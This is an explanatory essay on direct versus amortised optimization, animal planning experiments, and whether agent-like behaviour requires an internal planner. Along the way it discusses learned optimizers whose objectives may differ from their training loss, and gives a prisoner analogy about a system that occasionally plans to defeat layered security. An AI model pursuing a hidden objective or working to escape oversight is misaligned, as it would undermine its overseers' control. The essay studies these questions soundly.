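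The training target contains the share of search visits each move received, but not the sequences of moves the search explored. The network might therefore match the shares by recognising patterns on the board or by doing some look-ahead of its own.

The copy is also imperfect. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network chose the wrong move, most of which called for a sacrifice. They report that the search-based target would have put almost all its weight on the right move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result from the position after the right move than from the position after the move it chose. So playing out those two moves and comparing the predictions would have corrected nearly all of these errors.

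### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, provides terms for this contrast. A *direct optimizer* works out an answer for each new situation when it arises. Given a situation *s*, it looks for the action *a* that maximises a predicted score *U*(*s*, *a*). An *amortised optimizer* learns a function from situations to answers. Training looks for weights *φ* that minimise

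Σ loss(*f*(*s*ᵢ; *φ*), *a*ᵢ), summed over examples *i*

where *a*ᵢ is a good answer for situation *s*ᵢ. The finished system just calculates *f*(*s*; *φ*). Tree search is direct, and a network that imitates it is amortised.

"Amortise" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over many uses. If each search takes 1,000 forward passes and the training set contains 10 million searched positions, the searches take 10 billion passes in total. A network that answers in one pass saves 999 passes per move, so it makes up for the searches after about 10 million moves, not counting the computation used to adjust the weights. If someone needs the answer to only one position, running the search takes less computation than training a network.

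Millidge also counts temporal-difference learning as amortised, although it has no list of correct answers to copy. In place of a correct answer it uses *r* + *γV*(*s*′), which depends on another of the program's estimates, the value of the next state. A search can give better targets from the beginning, but it needs a world model. Chess programs have an exact one in the rules of the game, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn one first.

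With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer with an accurate model would find the best action, whereas an amortised optimizer would give the best prediction of the answers in its training data. If a shallow search produced those answers, perfect imitation would reproduce the search's mistakes. Leela partly avoids this limit because its training targets improve as the network does. Like Leela, many practical systems combine the two approaches, using learned estimates to decide which lines a search should examine.

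*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares an amortised network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move, which is probably too little time to work through a tree of variations. The grandmaster relies on habits of judgement formed over years of play, including many long calculations. The move is therefore a product of earlier optimization, though the grandmaster is not optimizing when choosing it.

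The comparison works well for where the skill comes from, but less well for how extra time is used. A grandmaster given an hour will start to calculate. Leela's network has fifteen layers and does the same amount of computation on every position, so it can use extra time only if a separate program, such as the tree search, runs it repeatedly. A language model is less restricted, because it can write out intermediate steps and then read them.

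Training an amortised optimizer could also produce a direct one inside the network, which would be a learned optimizer. Millidge thought networks with a fixed number of layers were poorly suited to this, because search repeats the same operations many times. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes a similar argument and expects networks to learn a mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search. One reader replied that a network might have room to repeat a search procedure in every layer if the procedure helped with enough different tasks. So "amortised", like "model-free", describes how a system is trained, not what it does afterwards.

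A network that imitates search can fail when the rules change. If stalemate, normally a draw, became a win for the player who forces it, the network on its own would still avoid stalemates in winning positions. A tree search using the new rule would correctly score any stalemate it reached. But where the search stopped before the end of the game, it would rely on the old network's predictions, which would still be wrong.

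An agent that does not plan can still respond correctly to changes that its training covered. Suppose the robot at the fork can see which food lies at each end, and that it practised with both arrangements. It can store four values, one for each turn under each arrangement, and after a swap it will turn the right way immediately. It behaves just like a planner that has been told about the swap, although it has never compared two routes. With twenty such features, each present or absent, a table would have to cover more than a million arrangements. A neural network can handle many arrangements it has never met if they resemble the ones in training, and Millidge notes that an amortised system's performance in new situations depends entirely on how well it generalises in this way. To tell a planner from a well-trained network by behaviour alone, an experimenter needs a change that the network's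 training did not prepare it for.

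## Animals that seem to plan

The digger wasp is the best-known example of an animal whose routine breaks down when an experimenter changes its surroundings. A female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she repeated this forty times in a row.

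*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this version spread. Dennett used it for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Both took the story from Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain in the 1960s. Wooldridge seems to have taken it from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors. The same paragraph of that book also describes an American wasp that dragged her prey straight in after it had been moved a number of times, but Wooldridge left this out.

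The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the original experiment in 1879, got different results from two colonies of the same species. In one, the wasps kept inspecting the burrow for as long as he kept moving the cricket. In the other, they began pulling it straight in after a few trials. In the largest study Keijzer found, reported in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps inspected the burrow every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

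Even the wasps that repeat the visit may have a good reason. Some turn round inside the burrow so they can drag the prey in, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck. But a wasp that breaks the loop isn't necessarily planning, since a second routine might take over when the first keeps failing. The test shows how flexible a wasp is, but a flexible animal may still never predict the results of its actions.

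### Maps and detours

Psychologists have designed experiments in which a planner and an animal with stored habits should behave differently. In one, reported in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with many junctions. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found none for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, this group made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed all along. Tolman called this *latent learning*, because the rats had apparently learned the layout without showing it until they had a reason to.

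If nothing but food could strengthen a turn, the third group should have improved slowly from the eleventh day. Critics replied that the rats might have had other rewards, such as being taken out of the maze. Consistent with this, the rats that never found food also made somewhat fewer errors over the days. Perhaps all the rats had formed weak habits of turning the right way, and food only made them use those habits. Or they may have learned a successor representation of where they tended to go, which was enough for Russek and colleagues' simulated agent to pass a similar test.

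Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment is harder to explain in this way. Three paths of different lengths led to food, and the rats learned to prefer shorter paths to longer ones. The short and middle paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, a rat that ran down the short path had to turn back. A rat that worked through its preferences in order would then try the middle path, which was also blocked. Most of the rats took the longest path instead.

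Later detour experiments had mixed results, which varied with the design of the maze. Tolman and Honzik used raised tracks without walls, so their rats may have been able to see where the paths joined. An animal can also make a detour without having learned a map. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, describe inexperienced chicks that walk away from an object they want to get round a barrier. They take this as evidence of something beyond associative learning, the learning of links between events or between actions and their results. That seems right, but natural selection could have given chicks an innate response to barriers.

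### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's action depends on what its result is worth now. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, until the rats refused that kind. When the lever was returned without any pellets, the rats that refused the earned pellets pressed it less than those that refused the free ones.

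Withholding the pellets was essential because, if pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something nasty. A stored value for pressing would not have changed, because no rat had pressed the lever and received a spoiled pellet. Illness in general can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had been ill. The rats must have used some information about which food the lever produced.

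This sensitivity can disappear with practice. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After the pellets were spoiled, the rats with less training pressed the lever less. The rats with more training would no longer eat the pellets, but they still pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were good. An action can therefore depend at first on its expected result and later become a habit, and someone who watched only the training would see the rat press the lever in both cases.

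The effect of overtraining is less reliable than textbooks often suggest. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that rats trained on two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. De Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to produce the effect in people in five experiments. Passing the devaluation test also requires only one step of look-ahead. A rat needs only to remember which pellet a press produces and combine this with how much it currently wants that pellet. It does not need to compare longer sequences of actions.

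### A two-step choice

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a task that tests people for both kinds of choice on every trial. Suppose a player chooses between a blue and a green card. Blue leads to room 1 on 70% of trials and to room 2 on 30%, and green does the reverse. In each room the player chooses between two more options, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

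The revealing trials are those with an unlikely move between the cards and the rooms. Say the player picks blue, lands in room 2 against the odds, and wins. A player who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will pick blue again. A player who uses the odds will see that green is the better way back to room 2. If the win raises the estimated value of room 2 to 0.6, and room 1 stands at 0.4, the calculation is:

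- Blue: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
- Green: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

Daw and colleagues found that a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the increase was smaller when an unlikely move had followed that choice. They concluded that people combine model-free and model-based learning.

Researchers have challenged both halves of that conclusion. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) pointed out that a practised player could learn a rule such as "if the last win was in room 2, choose green", a cached response to a remembered event that produces choices much like a planner's. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people given fuller instructions made almost entirely model-based choices, so some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from participants misunderstanding the task. People can certainly plan, but even with them it is hard to tell from choices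 alone how much planning a task involved.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

Evidence that an animal plans for a later occasion usually comes from a *spoon test*. The name comes from an Estonian folktale, retold in Science News' *Mental Leap*, about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In an animal version, the animal has to pick up a tool when it can't yet use it.

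Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, taught ten bonobos and orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape handle several tools, a quarter of which were suitable. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and use any suitable tool it had kept.

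The apes succeeded about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. A quarter of the tools were suitable, but an ape could also fail by taking no tool or by leaving one in the waiting room, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Individual apes differed widely. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. After a 14-hour overnight delay, Dokana brought back the right tool in 7 of 11 trials and a bonobo named Kuno did so in 8 of 12.

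Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In one, the apparatus was out of sight when the apes chose, and they still did better than the baseline. In the other, apes new to the study got a reward just for bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus to use it on. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that the apes should have done well here too if they had merely linked carrying the tool with food, but most did not.

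Ravens did better. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for tool use or bartering, since they don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen wild ones barter. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), taught hand-raised ravens to open a box with a stone and to swap a token for food. The birds also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the tests, a raven chose an object from a tray and could use it later in a different place. Five birds took part, four in each task at first.

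| Test, in the order given | Delay before use | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful object and three useless ones | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| Same, plus a small food reward | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Useful object and three useless ones | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Same, plus a small food reward | None | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens later exchanged only about 78% of the tokens they took in the opening test. Kabadayi and Osvath gave three reasons for crediting the birds with planning. Every bird chose the useful object on its first trial in each task, so the birds hadn't formed a habit during the tests. They often passed up the small reward, although they took it every time when the tray held no stone or token. They passed it up more often when they could use the object straight away, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as a sign that the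 birds were considering when they would need the object.

Hampton (2019) replied in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the experiments do not demonstrate planning, and called for experiments that explicitly test other explanations.

### A learner that never looks ahead

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked one of those explanations out in detail. His model combines two long-studied forms of learning. In Pavlovian learning, a stimulus gains value from what follows it, and in instrumental learning, an action does. Each time the simulated animal meets a stimulus, acts, and meets a new stimulus, the model updates two memories:

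Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *v* is the stored value of taking that action towards the old stimulus, and *w* is the learned value of the old stimulus. The new stimulus has inborn value *u*′ and learned value *w*′, and *α* is the learning rate. This is the temporal-difference update without a discount for delay. It produces *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that leads to a reward becomes rewarding. Animal trainers rely on this when they pair a click with food and then use the click to reward a new trick.

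In Lind's model of a raven learning to pick up a token and give it to a person for food, the food has a value of 6 and the learning rate is 0.2. If learned values start at 0, the first exchange raises the value of seeing the person to 1.2 but leaves the token's value at 0. On the second exchange, picking up the token leads to seeing the person, which now has some value, so the token's value rises to 0.24. After 35 exchanges, the number of training trials the real ravens had, the token's value is almost as high as the food's.

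To choose, the model turns the stored values of the available actions into probabilities:

Pr(action) = exp(*βv*) / Σ exp(*βv*), summed over the available actions

A larger *β* makes the model favour the highest value more strongly, and Lind set it at 1. He started every action at a value of 1 and assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which lower the value of taking one to about 0.33. Training raises the value of taking the token to 5.98, but the value of taking the stone, after eight trials, to only 3.15. Without the small penalties and idle responses in Lind's program, the formula gives a 99% chance of choosing the token from a tray that also holds three useless objects, and about an 85% chance of choosing the stone. The real ravens chose the token on 99% of trials and the stone on 89%.

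At the tray, the model only compares stored numbers and doesn't predict that the person will return. It can also pass up the small food reward, which Lind valued at 2, because the token is worth more. The model has no impulse to restrain, even though this choice looks like self-control.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study with the same settings. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, as in the experiments, partly because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. The model also reproduced the apes' improvement over the first two tests and their drop when the tool changed. Its predictions were least accurate for the control in which apes could not use the tool they brought back. The real apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind suggests that the link between tool and reward was unclear to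 them, so their failure does not necessarily mean that they had planned in the other tests.

The simulation also matched the real ravens less closely on the small reward than Lind's summary implies. In the token task, the simulated ravens almost never took the small reward, whereas the real ones took it in 15 of 56 trials. Either a planner or an associative learner could produce the real ravens' result if it valued delayed food less.

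Several assumptions do most of the work in the simulations:

- **Tools can become valuable.** When Lind removed the learned value of stimuli, the model never learned to choose the tool and increasingly took the small reward.
- **The tests keep teaching.** Correct choices usually led to food during the tests, which kept the stored values high. Devaluation experiments avoid this by withholding the reward.
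- **Values last.** Lind treated them as long-term memories, so a delay of 17 hours was not much of an obstacle.
- **The animals already have everyday skills.** They know how to hold objects and move between rooms. The model therefore explains why a raven chooses the token better than it explains why the raven keeps it.

The simulated apes also faced an easier task than the real ones. Lind had them choose one object from four, whereas Mulcahy and Call's apes could take any number of objects, according to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013). The simulations show that choosing the right object in these experiments is not enough to establish planning, though they don't show that the animals learned in the way the model does.

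### The replies and the crows

The ravens' first trials are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because the birds had learned to value the objects in training. The effect of delay is harder to dismiss. Lind points out that every choice of the right object led to food when there was no delay, but only every second choice did when the birds had to wait. However, the ravens were perfect from the first trial without a delay, before they could have learned about this difference. That test came last, though, after the birds had earned many more rewards with the same objects.

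In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended their conclusion that ravens plan flexibly. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in areas for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind replied that his model meets this definition, and it does. But the model never forms or evaluates a course of action, which suggests that the definition is too broad. Bush and colleagues' three conditions would exclude the model.

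Osvath and Persson had already offered another argument against the associative account. In an earlier study by Dufour and Sterck, chimpanzees that had learned to swap an object for food failed to collect the object when they could swap it only later. If apes simply took whatever had earned them the most food, these chimpanzees should have succeeded. When Osvath and Persson repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, both species could do the task. The earlier failure counts against the simplest associative account, but it might have had other causes, such as the absence of a person when the chimpanzees chose.

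A better test would offer several tools that had all earned food before, only one of which would be useful next time. In one study, children under five saw a problem and then chose at random between two valued objects, only one of which could solve it, even though they remembered the problem. They might well have passed an ordinary spoon test, in which only one object has any value.

In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows a sequence of tasks with screens between the stages. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to get a stone out of a tube, ignore another stick elsewhere, and then drop the stone into a box to release meat. In another, the crow had a stone from the start, so it had to go straight to the meat without fetching a stick. When the experimenters mixed three such problems, four of eight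 crows learned to solve them, after 25 to 69 trials.

Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead. The crows clearly remembered things they couldn't see, which Lind's model doesn't do. But they could also have learned what to do over dozens of rewarded trials. The best evidence came when they had to choose between two types of apparatus for the first time. Three crows were right in 16 to 18 of their first 20 trials when the problem began with a stick, but none reached the same standard within 20 trials when it began with a stone. Whatever they had learned did not carry over easily. Gruber and colleagues suggest that stones may be harder for the crows to handle or to keep in mind.

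Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed an experiment specifically to meet the associative objection. The team included researchers from both sides of the dispute, among them Thomas Suddendorf, a prominent critic of claims about animal foresight, and registered its methods in advance. The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform, and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised a fixed sequence with the tube:

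1. The crow saw the apparatus, with food in it, for one minute.
2. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and some food.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the apparatus with whatever it had chosen.

In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser, which had never appeared in this sequence before. The stick had earned the most food during practice, so a crow choosing by the tools' value should have taken it. Four of the nine crows that entered training reached the test. Three of them chose the right tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Random choice among the five objects would give an average of 2 correct choices in 10. The crows never took the ball or the apple, but the three successful birds still beat chance if we count only the tools.

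These results rule out a fixed preference for the most rewarded tool, but not a stored link between each apparatus and its tool. A crow that remembered seeing the platform could take the stone because the two had been paired in training, without predicting that it would meet the platform again. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, given the delays and the new combinations, but accept that they can't exclude it. They propose a control in which the experimenter removes or destroys the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that relies on the stored link should still take the stone, whereas a crow that chooses tools for later use should take the apple, because it would no longer expect to need the stone.

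## Whether agent-like behaviour requires a planner inside

A crow that left the stone behind after seeing its apparatus destroyed would pass a harder test than the one Boeckle and colleagues gave. But it might have learned only that broken things don't produce food. Each new test rules out some cached responses and leaves others possible. Perhaps only a planner could reach a certain level of success across a wide enough range of situations. Whether that is true depends partly on what we call a planner. Some philosophers and AI researchers also doubt that a system's internal workings determine whether it has goals.

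### The bottle cap and the thermostat

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes optimizing from having been optimized. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The cap's designer, who searched through possible shapes, was an optimizer.

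Gradient descent is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for those that reduce the loss. If it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a *learned optimizer*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". The term implies only that the network's calculation is a search, not that a little agent is hidden inside. The learned optimizer's objective is whatever it scores options by, which may differ from the loss.

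The best argument for this definition is that structure helps to predict what a system will do in new conditions. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it searches for routes to red things, it may navigate just as skilfully in a maze with blue doors but end up at a red chair. A network that had memorised turns would be more likely to get lost. *Behavior versus structure*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, says that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. The claim about structure is too strong, since a planner with a bad map can also fail, but knowing a system's structure does help us work out which changes to worry about.

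Dennett instead starts from how we predict behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his essay "True Believers", describes three ways to do this. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics, and the *design stance* assumes the thing will work as designed. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all it takes for a system to have beliefs and desires. A thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, because we can say that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer.

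This account describes how people recognise goals in each other without examining anyone's brain. It also allows for differences of degree. If we connected a simple thermostat to a water tank, its "belief" would be about the water level. A robot with cameras and many ways of acting is much harder to reinterpret, because it would notice the change and respond. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics without mentioning beliefs. He thinks they would still miss a real pattern in human behaviour. That pattern could exist even if nothing in the brain matched it piece by piece, so failing to find a "goal" among someone's neurons would not show that the person had none.

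Hubinger and colleagues allow for this idea. They call whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize its "behavioral objective", and accept that arguably even a brick has one, such as behaving exactly like a brick. Dennett can reply that this description doesn't let us predict anything we didn't already know, whereas useful talk of goals lets us predict a lot from very little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops Dennett's view mathematically and treats goals as part of a perspective that an observer can choose to take.

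Whether the wall follower "wants" to get out may depend on how we choose to describe it. Describing it as wanting to get out works well in mazes without loops and badly in a maze with one. But however we describe the robot, it doesn't compare routes. In a neural network, deciding what counts as a comparison takes more interpretation, but interventions can still show that some descriptions of how the network works are wrong.

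### People as a problem case

Hubinger and colleagues use people as their main example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, natural selection. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI risk, objects in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people don't fit the definition. He thinks people usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision, and that habit largely determines the choice by suggesting those options. He also says that nobody has found an explicit objective in the brain that a person uses to score the options.

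Barnett also describes a small network in a game where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could follow a wall until a key comes into view and then head for it. An observer would say it wants keys, and it might keep collecting them after they stop being useful, all without running a search. He argues that if the worry is that a system will skilfully pursue the wrong thing, the definition leaves out some of the systems that could do so.

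One reply to Barnett compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, while Carol never does, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each fail one time in ten, Carol will find all five open once in 100,000 times, but Bob will look for a way to make them fail together. A guard should therefore treat Bob like Alice, even though planning explains little of what he does.

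The reply is convincing about people, who do sometimes plan. It is also a reason to ask whether a system ever searches, rather than whether search explains everything it does. Barnett is still right that requiring an explicit objective is strict. A person can compare two holidays by imagining each, without having a single formula for a good life, and this counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition.

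Other systems fall outside the definition because they have a model and a target but never search among alternatives. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which might track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

If goals are whatever predicts behaviour well, we should be able to measure them without examining a system's internals. In an early attempt in 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system was an "agent" with a goal rather than "just a device". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the test had been tried only in small grid worlds.

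MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a more general score. Suppose that cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and that the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Then pick the level that best predicts the mouse, which here is 80%.
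3. Take the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the figure for a coin toss.

The result is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the score measures how far the behaviour is from random. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utilities does not change these scores.

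Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese, wandering about is as good a strategy as any, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The goal is also hard to identify, because the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Searching a network's activations for a goal has the same problem. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

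These objections show that a score is always relative to a candidate goal and a model of the situation. The score still isn't arbitrary, because an experimenter could swap the cheese for bread and see which goal still predicts the mouse's choices.

A more serious limit for our purposes is that the score depends only on the choices, so the arrow follower and the map searcher score the same as long as the exit stays in one place. Mazes with other exits would give them different scores, unless the engineer had painted arrows for those exits too.

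### Garrabrant's question

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. *Agent structure problem*, from the same wiki, calls the idea that it does a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it.

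A giant lookup table looks like an easy counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour requires a planner inside. The table has a row for every sequence of observations a robot could receive, and each row lists the action a good planner would take. The robot finds the row that matches its history and takes the listed action, so it behaves exactly like the planner without planning.

But someone had to fill in the table, and very few of the possible tables would get a robot out of a maze. The obvious way to find a good one is to run a planner and record its answers. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would still have to pick out the good one. Garrabrant therefore conjectured that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture in at least one of three places: the program, its causal history, or the process that brought the program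 to our attention. The arrow follower fits the conjecture because an engineer searched the maze before painting the arrows.

The technician who kept the better of two lists is a harder case. The final list gets the robot out, although nobody predicted where any turn would lead. A defender of the conjecture can say that the repeated trials were themselves a search, with the maze serving as its own model. A discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth's 2022 version of the question, raises the same possibility for natural selection. Garrabrant was inclined to make his definition broad enough to include evolution. But if any process that gains information about outcomes counts as a search, the conjecture is nearly trivial.

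Even if the longer conjecture is true, we can't predict what a robot will do when the exit moves unless we know whether the planner is in the robot.

### How large a table would have to be

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) looks for conditions under which agent-like behaviour would imply an internal planner. He proposes taking a large class of policies, running each in a large class of environments, and discarding the policies that perform badly. He then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. That structure consists of a world model, a module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of which results the agent values.

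The environments have to vary. Altair gives mazes without loops as an example of a class that is too simple, because a policy of following the left wall solves them all. A high performance threshold isn't enough, because a lookup table can reproduce any good policy. He therefore adds a limit on *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the policy down.

That limit quickly rules out tables. If a robot can receive *k* different observations at each step, there are *k*^*T* possible sequences of *T* observations, and a full table needs a row for each. A robot that senses only whether there is a wall in front, to the left and to the right has 2³ = 8 possible observations. After 20 steps the table needs 8²⁰ rows, about a billion billion, and after 100 steps it needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of those sequences could never occur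 in a real maze, but the number that could occur would still grow quickly in a varied class of mazes. A program that builds a map and searches it stays the same length however long the robot walks, although it needs more memory as it runs.

Let *s* be a policy's degree of agent structure, with 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent. Let *d* be how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and let *ℓ* be the length limit. The theorem Altair hopes for would supply a function *g* such that every surviving policy has

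*s* ≥ *g*(*d*, *T*, *ℓ*)

The lower bound *g* should approach 1 as the shortfall shrinks, the running time grows and the length limit tightens. The limit can't fall below the length of a real agent, or no good policy would fit within it. Someone could then calculate how much of a planner a network must contain from its size, running time and performance.

Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he hasn't defined agent structure or most of the other terms. He allows that some policies may perform perfectly in the long run without agent structure, and says a proof of this would be just as exciting. The length limit excludes only policies that are too long. The wall follower's rule fits in a sentence, so any limit that admits a planner also admits that rule. Excluding short rules of thumb requires environments in which they fail, and nobody has shown which environments those are.

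Brute force can also produce robust success. One example from the discussion of Wentworth's post is a nuclear bomb, which has much the same result almost anywhere because hardly anything can withstand it.

### Results since 2024

Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how many correct answers it takes to exclude a table when we know the size of a program. Suppose a program answers 1,000 different questions correctly and every answer is different. A table would hold *N* = 2,000 distinct entries, counting questions and answers separately. Even with the most efficient code, each entry takes about log₂ *N* bits, so the table takes at least

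*N* log₂ *N* = 2,000 × 10.97 ≈ 22,000 bits

If the program is only 20,000 bits long, it isn't a lookup table. A table with repeated answers would take less space, so a tester should choose questions with varied answers.

Harwood calls this a very weak *selection theorem*, meaning a result that infers something about a system's structure from how well it performs. It doesn't show that the program calculates the intended function, because the function it actually calculates may differ on untested questions. It also doesn't rule out a mixture of calculation and lookup. For instance, a program could square the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and looking up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood counts this as calculating the function, because the program has captured something general about it. Most practical programs probably mix the two methods, and most brains may too.

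*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its world, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that cannot see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives a requirement for memory as well. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the way ahead leads to the exit with 90% probability in one and 10% in the other. A robot in one of them must bet on whether it will reach the exit. If its memory doesn't distinguish the corridors, it must bet the same way in both, and it will be right half the time on average. A robot that remembers how it got there can be right 90% of the time. An agent that does nearly as well as possible on many such bets must remember whatever distinguishes the cases.

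Nayebi stresses that the tasks determine what an agent has to represent, so no theorem can show that it must keep distinctions its tasks never test. An agent can also remember which corridor it is in without planning a route.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much a single optimal policy reveals about its environment. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*^*n* fixed policies. If we know nothing at first about how actions lead from state to state, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which is best gives us *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits.

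That is the capacity of 100 floor tiles with one of four arrows painted on each. So a policy stored as a table can contain all the information the theorem requires, and Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of any internal model. None of these theorems shows that a successful system must represent a goal or compare courses of action, so that part of Garrabrant's question is still open.

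### What might lead training to produce a search

Training might still produce planners often, even if success doesn't require them. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the conditions that would make this more or less likely, beginning with the variety of the tasks. They measure effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning responses directly, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits of its own in every situation. The total effort that reaches each situation is then

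(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, putting all 1,000 bits into tuning provides 100 bits for each kind, while putting them all into search provides 20. With 1,000 kinds, tuning provides 1 bit for each and search still provides 20. Search does better when there are many kinds of situation because the same search works in all of them, while tuning has to be divided among them.

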